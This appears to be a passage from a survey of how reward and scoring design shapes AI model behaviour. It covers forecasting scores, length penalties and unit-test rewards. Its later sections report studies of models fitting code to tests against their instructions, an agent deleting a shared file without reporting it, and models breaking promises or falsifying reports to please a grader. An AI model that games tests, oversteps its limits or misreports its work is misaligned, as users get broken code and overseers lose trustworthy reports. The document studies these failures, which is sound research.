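| Best conventional model | 34.9% | 81.3% | 30.9 | 13,174 |
| Always the mean | 3.1% | 37.6% | 50.6 | 17,631 |

The language model was the most likely to be nearly right, but its squared error was worse than that of always answering with the mean, and about the same as that of always answering "0 minutes". The derivation predicts this for a reward that ignores how far a miss falls outside the window. Under such a reward, a model loses no more by calling a five-hour incident 10 minutes long than by calling it four hours long. But the figures don't show whether the model's wrong answers were too high or too low, so a few very large overestimates could also explain part of the result.

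As expected, widening the reward's tolerance from 10 to 30 minutes with the same model reduced the mean absolute error by 2.9% but also reduced the share of forecasts within 5 minutes by 11.3%.

Fang and colleagues also tried a pass-fail reward with a 30-minute tolerance and no partial credit, on a different model. Under that rule, a forecaster who knew only the overall spread of durations would do best by answering about 30 minutes, the middle of the range from 0 to 60, even though the median is 13. The share of forecasts within 5 minutes was about 38.5%, down from 43.1% with partial credit. The share within 30 minutes, which the reward was based on, also fell, from 80.7% to about 77.2%. The change in the best answer can't explain the second drop. A likelier cause is the weak learning signal, since a pass-fail reward gives every passing forecast for an alert the same score.

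The model also fell short of the ideal when the reward was minus the absolute error. That reward should have produced the lowest absolute error, but the error was about 39.4 minutes, compared with 38.5 under partial credit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) shows that a reward that declines smoothly with the error equals the average result of a pass-fail check with a randomly drawn tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 minutes, a forecast that is off by 12 minutes passes 60% of the time, so its reward is 0.6. The paper uses an exponential distribution of tolerances, which has no upper limit, so reducing even a large error raises the reward a little.

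Drawing the tolerance at random repairs the learning signal but still doesn't reward reporting the mean. In the task-duration example, if the tolerance is drawn from an exponential distribution with a very small average, the best report is near the mode of 0.37 hours. As the average tolerance grows, the best report approaches the median of 1 hour.

### The PHM score

Unequal penalties are common in predictive maintenance, where a model estimates how many more cycles a machine will run before it fails. An estimate that is too low wastes some working life, while one that is too high may lead to a breakdown. The 2008 PHM challenge, named after the field of prognostics and health management, introduced a score that reflects this difference. As *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* sets it out, if d is the predicted life minus the true life, the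 penalty is

exp(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or more, and exp(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative.

The penalty is 6.39 for predicting failure 20 cycles too late and 3.66 for predicting it 20 cycles too early. Penalties grow so fast that predicting one engine's failure 50 cycles too late adds as much to the total as predicting the failures of 86 engines 10 cycles too late each.

Because of this growth, the best report moves further from the mean as the model becomes less certain, and the gap grows faster than the uncertainty. The table shows how many cycles below the mean a model should predict if its belief is a bell curve. The last column is for a squared error that counts double when the prediction is too high, which *MBQG-Net* uses in training to approximate the PHM score's heavier penalty for high predictions.

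| Standard deviation of belief | PHM score | Squared error, double if too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 cycles | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 40 cycles | 19.9 | 11.0 |

The substitute is about as cautious as the PHM score at moderate uncertainty but much less cautious at high uncertainty. Neither column is wrong, since the *MBQG-Net* paper calls its ratio a rule of thumb, not an estimate of real maintenance costs. But a mechanic who mistakes the prediction for a best estimate and then adds a safety margin allows for the same risk twice.

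The cleanest measurement of such a shift comes from Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*. They trained two neural networks, identical except for the penalty, on synthetic data about industrial machines. One network's penalty was about six times as large for overestimating remaining life as for underestimating it, and the other's was about twice as large. The first network predicted systematically lower values than the second. Both networks predicted poorly, explaining only 14% and 10% of the variation in remaining life, and unequal penalties should matter most when predictions are this uncertain.

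The PHM score can rank a less accurate model higher. In *Deep Learning with Dynamically Weighted Loss Function*, a new training method made two engine models predict earlier failures. Their average error rose, but their PHM scores improved.

Evidence that training directly on the PHM score makes predictions earlier is weaker. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, trained an engine model this way and reports that most of its predictions were too low, but the average prediction was 1.1 cycles too high. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same spread, predictions averaging about 5 cycles too low would have scored best. The paper also gives two different sets of results for the same test, so its results are inconclusive.

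Using the score only to choose among models seems to have less effect. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tuned five kinds of model on engine data, once for ordinary accuracy and once for the PHM score. The shares of predictions that were too high and too low differed by 9.06 percentage points after tuning for accuracy and by 9.11 after tuning for the PHM score. That measure doesn't show which share was larger, so it could miss a shift from mostly late to mostly early predictions.

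### Paying for an interval

An evaluator can ask a model to express its uncertainty as an interval, such as a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If the evaluator rewards every interval that contains the truth, the model can earn the reward with a range from zero to infinity. If the evaluator instead checks that 90% of the intervals contain the truth, the model can pass by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time.

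The interval score, or Winkler score, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty grows by 1 for each unit of width and by 20 for each unit by which the truth falls outside the interval. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 for width and removes 20 if the truth lies above it, so raising it lowers the expected penalty until the chance of the truth lying above it is 5%. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5th percentile. The score therefore combines two unequal linear penalties, one for each end. In the task-duration example, the best 90% interval runs from 0.19 to 5.18 hours. If the task then takes 6 hours, the penalty is about 5.0 for the width and 16.4 for the miss.

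Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the intervals that language models give for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models answered in powers of ten, so an interval from 12 to 14 meant between a trillion and a hundred trillion. On average, intervals that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer:

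| Requested coverage | Stated intervals | Intervals from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

So the model's internal probabilities were more spread out than its stated intervals suggested. The wider intervals improved the interval score at 95% and 99% but worsened it at 90%, where the added penalty for width was larger than the reduction in the penalty for misses.

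These results show overclaiming but not that a payoff caused it, because Epstein and colleagues didn't train models under different interval payoffs. The models they tested were also small and are now old.

Their main repair, conformal prediction, adjusts the finished intervals. It measures how far the correct answers to a set of known questions fell outside the model's intervals, then widens every new interval by an amount that would have covered the required share of those answers. This brought coverage close to the requested level and cut GPT-4o-mini's average penalty for 99% intervals from 238 to 109. The coverage guarantee holds only on average, and only if new questions resemble the old ones. Because every interval gets the same extra width, the repair doesn't help a reader tell hard questions from easy ones.

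The reverse error, underconfidence, appears when the evaluator fixes the width and asks for the confidence. In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), answers counted as right if they fell within 20 years of the truth. Models stated an average confidence of 80.5% but were right 92.0% of the time. The paper attributes this to confidence that responds too little to how hard a question is. Similarly, asking GPT-4o-mini for intervals with 99% coverage instead of 90% raised its actual coverage by only one percentage point.

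## Length limits and token budgets in training

Most current language models write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, sometimes over tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Every token takes computing time, and long responses also slow down training because a batch often has to wait for its longest response. Developers therefore limit or penalize length, which makes the reward depend on the length of the response as well as on the answer.

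### How developers charge for length

The simplest rule stops every response at a fixed number of tokens and marks it wrong if it has not reached an answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, objects that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Its own rule starts charging before the limit. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a response of n tokens, if n is above 16,384, also loses

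(n − 16,384)/4,096.

The loss reaches a full point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt. If the target is T tokens and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

C − 0.0003 × |T − n|.

A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, whether it is too long or too short, so a model that solves a problem early gains by padding. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats T as a maximum. Its reward is

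C × (0.5 + α(T − n)),

with the bracket kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.5 at the maximum length, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter, and nothing if it is at least 1,667 tokens longer.

Companies use variants of all these rules. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training on both L1 rewards, with stated budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Many newer models let users choose a level of effort. The developers of Kimi K3 trained a separate model for each level with a reward that drops sharply at the budget, then combined the models into one, according to Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes controlling effort with a token penalty, which Lamb and colleagues class as linear. Beam, an open-weight model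 announced in October 2026, was trained with a reward that falls only for tokens beyond a budget that depends on the effort level, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Stopping at 60% when more thought would help

Suppose a model close to its token limit would be right 60% of the time if it answered now. Thinking further would raise that to 80% if it finished, but there is a 30% risk that it would hit the limit first. If an unfinished response counts as wrong, thinking further succeeds 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the time, so the model does better by answering now. It should continue only if the risk of hitting the limit is below 25%.

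The break-even risk depends on how training treats an unfinished response:

| Unfinished response | Answer now | Think further | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 0.60 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Scores −2, as in DAPO | 0.20 | −0.18 | 15% |
| Scores −1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 11% |
| Left out of training | 0.60 | 0.80 | None |

In the DAPO row, wrong answers score −1, and finished answers end before the length penalty begins. In the other rows, wrong answers score 0. The last row ignores unfinished responses, a method DAPO also tested. The model learns only from responses that finish, so longer thinking looks better no matter how often it fails to produce an answer.

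*VL Norm* (2025) compared the two DAPO methods on an arithmetic puzzle. Ignoring unfinished responses led to the longest responses and the gradual penalty led to the shortest, but neither improved performance. Both seemed to help on AIME 2024, a math competition. In *DAPO*, ignoring unfinished responses raised the score from 30 to 36, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. These steps were added in a fixed order, and the gains might differ in another order.

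The L1 maximum can make a model stop well before its limit. Suppose the maximum is 3,600 tokens, and the model would be right 60% of the time after 1,900 tokens and 80% of the time after 3,600. Its expected reward is 0.60 if it stops at 1,900 tokens but only 0.40 if it uses all 3,600, because a right answer at the maximum gets half the full reward. The trained model used fewer tokens than the version with exact targets, sometimes only half as many. But it was as accurate as the same base model trained without a length penalty, so most of the thinking it skipped would probably have helped little.

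### Over budget and under budget

Telling a model its budget is often not enough to make it comply. Lamb and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models write code to complete tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps, and told them at every turn how much of their budget was left. The 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of the tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the 4-billion-parameter model completed 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model exceeded it more than half the time.

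Training with a penalty for overspending improved both compliance with the budget and success within it. Some of the improvement came from models using their turns more efficiently. With only 10 turns, models trained under three of the penalties made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. A model trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever its budget.

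A reward of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, but its success rate within budget, averaged over budgets, was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method. A reward of 0 fell 3.3 points short. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit. This fits the table above, where a penalty of −1 lowers the break-even risk from 25% to 11%. The success rates don't show how many of the additional failures were tasks the agents abandoned.

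A model can also use far less than its budget. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with a budget of 32,000 and 387 with a budget of 4,000. The study therefore treats the two settings as repeated samples of one model, not as different levels of effort. Comparing them would show almost nothing about the value of more thinking.

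Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1's average length on math problems was within about 3% of the target, but responses that were too long offset ones that were too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't offset each other, was 18%. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, the average was off by about 20% to 40%. More training reduced these errors but slightly lowered accuracy at long targets, probably because the model became less likely to exceed the target on hard problems.

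Other measured losses in performance vary. In *DARTS* (2026), a larger length penalty reduced performance by 2–7% across several tasks. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a reward for short outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model at first gave shorter responses without losing accuracy, but its performance later declined. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that an ordinary length penalty shortened thinking by 5.9% on a set of math competition problems and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

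### A price per token or a cliff

A limit in training does not distort the model's decisions if it matches a real limit in use. If a user has a deadline or a spending cap, an unfinished response is worthless, and the model's chance of success from thinking further really is 56%, so stopping is the right decision. The distortion arises when the limit in training is tighter than the one in use. Aggarwal and Welleck, for example, were short of computing power and allowed 4,000 tokens in training but 8,000 in testing. A model that learns to stop early under a tight limit may keep doing so when it has more tokens available.

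If tokens cost money and there is no deadline, a constant price per token represents the cost better than a hard limit does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each token costs 0.00002. Thinking for another 5,000 tokens then costs 0.10, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. A further 15,000 tokens would cost 0.30, more than the 0.20 still available to gain. A hard limit doesn't penalize tokens below it, so a model has no incentive to save them on an easy problem, yet exceeding the limit by one token on a hard problem can forfeit the whole reward.

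A penalty per token can also make a model give up. *PACE* (2026) notes that if a solution needs L tokens, a right answer earns 1 minus the penalty times L, while an immediate wrong answer earns about 0, so the model gains by trying only if the penalty is below 1/L. In *The Halt Vector*, right answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. At a penalty of 0.0002, a right answer of average length earns 0.53 on an easy problem and −0.47 on a hard one. If the model has a 20% chance of solving the hard problem, the penalty has to be below about 0.00003 for trying to be worthwhile. Giving up is sensible if the penalty reflects what tokens actually cost. If a developer chose the penalty only to get shorter responses, the model may abandon problems that users would gladly pay it to solve.

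Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation can erase the size of a per-token penalty, just as it can erase the size of a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose four responses are all wrong and have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. After the division, the shortest gets a signal of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.00001 or 0.001 per token. In *The Halt Vector*, the model solved 57% of the 3,000 problems on all eight attempts and never solved 17%. With a linear token penalty and this division, training on the unsolved problems could only teach the model to give shorter wrong answers.

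DAPO avoids this by discarding groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. L1-Max avoids it by applying the length penalty only to right answers. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead increases the penalty for a wrong answer as the model leaves more of its budget unused. This removes the reward for quitting but could encourage padding. *CODA* (2026) found that rewarding length on wrong answers made responses much longer without making them more accurate.

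Some developers penalize length only past a threshold, and then gradually. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) sets each problem's budget at the median length of earlier correct responses. Beyond that budget, the penalty grows with the excess length and with how often the model already solves the problem, but it is always small enough that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one.

Lamb and colleagues' comparison of ten budget-based rewards does not show that smooth penalties are better. Averaged over budgets, success fell short of the best method by these amounts:

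| Reward | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Charge for overspending that adapts to how often the model overspends, plus a charge for the amount | 2.9 |
| Nothing for any response over budget | 3.3 |
| Price on all spending | 3.8 |
| Linear penalty beyond the budget | 14.0 |

The comparison favors cliffs, though, because it counts a success only if the agent stays within budget, which is the same condition the reward in the second row uses. A user willing to go slightly over budget for a right answer might rank the methods differently. Lamb and colleagues also used only one random seed in each setting.

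### A penalty that shortened answers and made more of them wrong

A smooth price can change more than length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat requests. The reward was the score from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus

λ × tokens/100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models for 600 steps at each value. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

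| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But at λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became less informative, with the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 72% to 65%. Training with λ = 0 barely changed the model's original TriviaQA accuracy of 56% or its calibration error of 0.26, so the penalty caused the decline.

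Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to reward models' bias towards confident answers, though they did not test directly whether the trained models relied more on this bias. Hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty also rewards dropping them. But most of the overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy, which was nearly four times as large as the rise in stated confidence. A loss of hedges alone doesn't explain why the model got more facts wrong.

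They didn't count refusals either, so some of the lost accuracy could come from questions the model declined to answer. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Why an audit can miss the displaced bias

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such audit can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response.

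In a simplified version of the proof, a reward model adds up a response's length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. The developer then removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the audit set, so the correction appears to affect only length. But they may be related in the responses of the language model that training starts from. Removing the reward for length improves quality if that model's longer responses tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. If length and confidence go together, the correction also changes confidence. The audit gives the same result in every case because it doesn't examine responses from the model being trained.

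The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, and the developer knows how strongly training will keep the model near its starting point, the developer can reweight the responses to estimate what training will do.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger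 than before. For two of the five models, choosing responses with the corrected reward lowered the win rate.

They propose training a model on the corrected reward, or using the reward to select responses, and then measuring both the quality of the results and features the correction did not target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They prove that this distinguishes removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, but only for the features the developer measures. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough reported results to make that distinction. In their own experiment, a developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

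## Coding tasks graded by tests, and scores that count several attempts

A reward model can give a wrong answer a higher score because the answer sounds sure. Coding tasks seem to avoid this problem, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. Developers use unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with an expected value. The usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

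The tests cover only a sample of what the user asked for. A real solution and one written only to pass the tests both earn 1, while an honest "I could not do this" earns 0, the same as broken code.

### The payoff from fitting the tests

Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. A real attempt has a 30% chance of passing the tests, and a shortcut, code written only to fit the tests, has an 80% chance. The first column below gives the expected reward from the tests alone. In the other two columns, a reviewer checks every passing submission and catches 60% of the shortcuts.

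| Choice | Tests alone | Caught shortcuts score 0 | Caught shortcuts score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Code written to fit the tests | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| "I could not do this" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a reviewer only cancels the reward for a shortcut, the shortcut still has a slightly higher expected reward than the real attempt. In general, if a caught shortcut loses L points, a shortcut that passes the tests has a higher expected reward than an honest admission only when its chance of escaping the reviewer is above L/(1 + L). The same threshold applies to a factual guess.

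Very large penalties also cause problems, because reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly flags one real solution in ten and the penalty is 9, a real solution that passes the tests earns an average of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which gives the model no incentive to try.

None of the three schemes gives credit for admitting failure, so a model with no chance of a real solution gets 0 whether it admits this or submits broken code and calls it finished. If a reward model that favors confident answers also scores the final message, a false claim of success gets a higher score than an honest admission.

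### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models take the shortcut. It uses two existing benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written task so that no honest solution can pass. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The models are instructed to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are flawed, so any pass means that the model broke its instructions.

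The benchmark has 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed value.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose wording to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original puzzles did not differ significantly between wordings. On the repair tasks, strict wording helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

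Giving models a way to quit helped more. In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests got a failure message and had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even though its instructions told it to stop if the tests were flawed. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The models earned no reward in these experiments, so the payoff table can't directly explain the drop. More likely, the models had learned to treat a failure message as a demand for passing code, and the flag gave them another way to finish.

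Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks, since honest programmers use the tests too. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored those scores but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing the tests.

Models cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. Harder tasks gave them no extra reason to cheat, because the honest chance of passing is zero on all the altered tasks. The cheating rate also counts only shortcuts that worked, and as Zhong and colleagues point out, a shortcut in a complicated project takes some understanding of the code.

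Two Claude models, tested as reviewers on the same transcripts, caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. Some agents avoided detection by presenting the forbidden behavior as compatibility with older versions of the software. At a 65% detection rate, a shortcut still scores higher on average than an honest admission unless the penalty for being caught is above about half a point.

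These rates measure what models do when honest success is impossible, a situation that is rarer in real work than in this benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in ordinary terminal and coding tasks, designed so that a program can detect their use without relying on a human or a language model.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

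The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. This definition is wider than the one in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates are not comparable. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

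The results do show that a high rate of cheating is avoidable, since the rates for Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight. But the tracker doesn't show how developers achieved the low rates, and an agent that cheats on few of Gray Swan's scenarios may still cheat on others.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, defining cheating as any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. It used an automated monitor to check the agents' reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. All five models cheated, and when they were asked about it afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. So a developer can't rely on a model's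 own account to find shortcuts the tests missed.

NIST argues that a solution the evaluator did not intend spoils a benchmark's measurement, even if no rule forbade it. Whether the model knew it was cheating doesn't matter to someone reading the score. NIST lists several cases from agent evaluations. Scale AI, a testing company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading later versions of the software in the project's history. NIST calls this "solution contamination", because the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates.

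Unintended solutions also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks as intended. One stops there and scores 60%. The other writes code just to pass the tests on the remaining tasks, succeeds on half of them, and scores 80%. A developer who chooses by score would therefore choose the model that cheats.

### Whether training makes models side with the grader

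When the tests match what the user wants, a model that follows the user's instructions and one that writes whatever passes the tests produce the same code and earn the same reward. They differ only where the tests and the instructions disagree. If that happens on 5 of 100 tasks, the first model can pass at most 95 of them, while the second can pass all 100. Training on test results can therefore favor the second model but never the first.

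Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this effect in OpenAI's o3. They took four versions of the model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then made copies of each version and trained them further on invented memos, articles and other documents, which gave the copies opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, and another learned the reverse. The measure of siding with the grader is

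share using single quotes when the grader wants them − share using single quotes when users want them.

A fixed taste for one style cancels out, so a positive difference means that the model follows the grader over the users. (For averages, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, because a share near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

They did this for three coding-style choices with no right answer and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 copies of each version. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late versions, whichever authority opposed it. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

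The effect was larger when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

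The late version's low rate in the last column would look like good behavior in an ordinary test, but the rate depended on what the model believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. The rise during training is therefore better supported than any claim about which authority a given model favours. They don't claim that the released o3 behaves this way.

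The same measure was higher in models that outside researchers had trained to exploit tests. For one of the style choices, the average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A model can apparently learn to exploit tests without becoming equally sensitive to graders in general.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests often conflict with instructions even when nobody plants the conflict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct work. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) breaks this figure down: in 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required function names that the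 task didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

OpenAI describes a task based on a change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem mentioned and still failed the tests.

The audit covered tasks that models often got wrong, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that did everything the descriptions asked, and met none of the hidden requirements in those 82 tasks, would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. Scoring above 83.6% requires lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fixes, and the audit found that models from three developers could reproduce some of those fixes exactly.

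When a solution must pass every test, one such fault is enough to fail a correct solution. If a task has 20 tests and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of correct solutions fail. In training, this lowers the expected reward for honest work but not for fitting the tests. The value for the real attempt in the first table would fall from 0.30 to 0.20.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark too.

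### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

Project maintainers would also reject some code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean about 30% of the tasks ended in a usable change. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the agents could do, since they didn't get comments and a chance to revise, as a human programmer would.

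FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, instead grades agents on whether their code would satisfy a project's maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that passing tests is now the minimum, and that code also has to meet the standards of the project it joins. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, which combines tests that the agent can't see with a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the code is clean and follows the project's conventions.

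This makes code that merely fits the tests less likely to score well, because the agent can't see the tests and the checklist covers things they don't measure. It also takes much more work, since maintainers have to write a checklist for every task. And the decision to merge is still pass-fail, so an agent that can't fix a bug fails even if it clearly explains why, which may save a maintainer hours of work.

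### One attempt, the best of several, or all of them

*ImpossibleBench* let models submit up to ten times on each task instead of once. This raised the average pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the versions with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. More attempts also give wrong code more chances to pass by luck. If each wrong submission has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%.

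The number of attempts and how the evaluator combines them can also change which answer a model should give. Suppose a model gets two attempts at a question with two candidate answers, and it assigns a 60% probability to A being right and 40% to B.

| What the model does | Average of the two | Best of two | Both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers A twice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answers each once | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
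| Picks A with a 60% chance each time | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

If only one attempt counts, or the score is the average of several, the model should give the likelier answer. If the score is the better of two attempts, it should give each answer once. If both attempts must be right, it should give the likelier answer twice, because two different answers can't both be right.

Evaluators usually run the attempts separately, so the model can't remember to give the other answer the second time. All it can do is choose A with some probability r on each attempt. Under best-of-two scoring, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if A is right and 1 − r² if B is right. With the 60% belief, the expected score is

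0.76 − (r − 0.6)²,

which is highest when r is 0.6. This is the Brier payoff, with r in place of the stated probability. A model trained to maximize it would give each answer as often as it thinks that answer is right, although nobody asked it for a probability.

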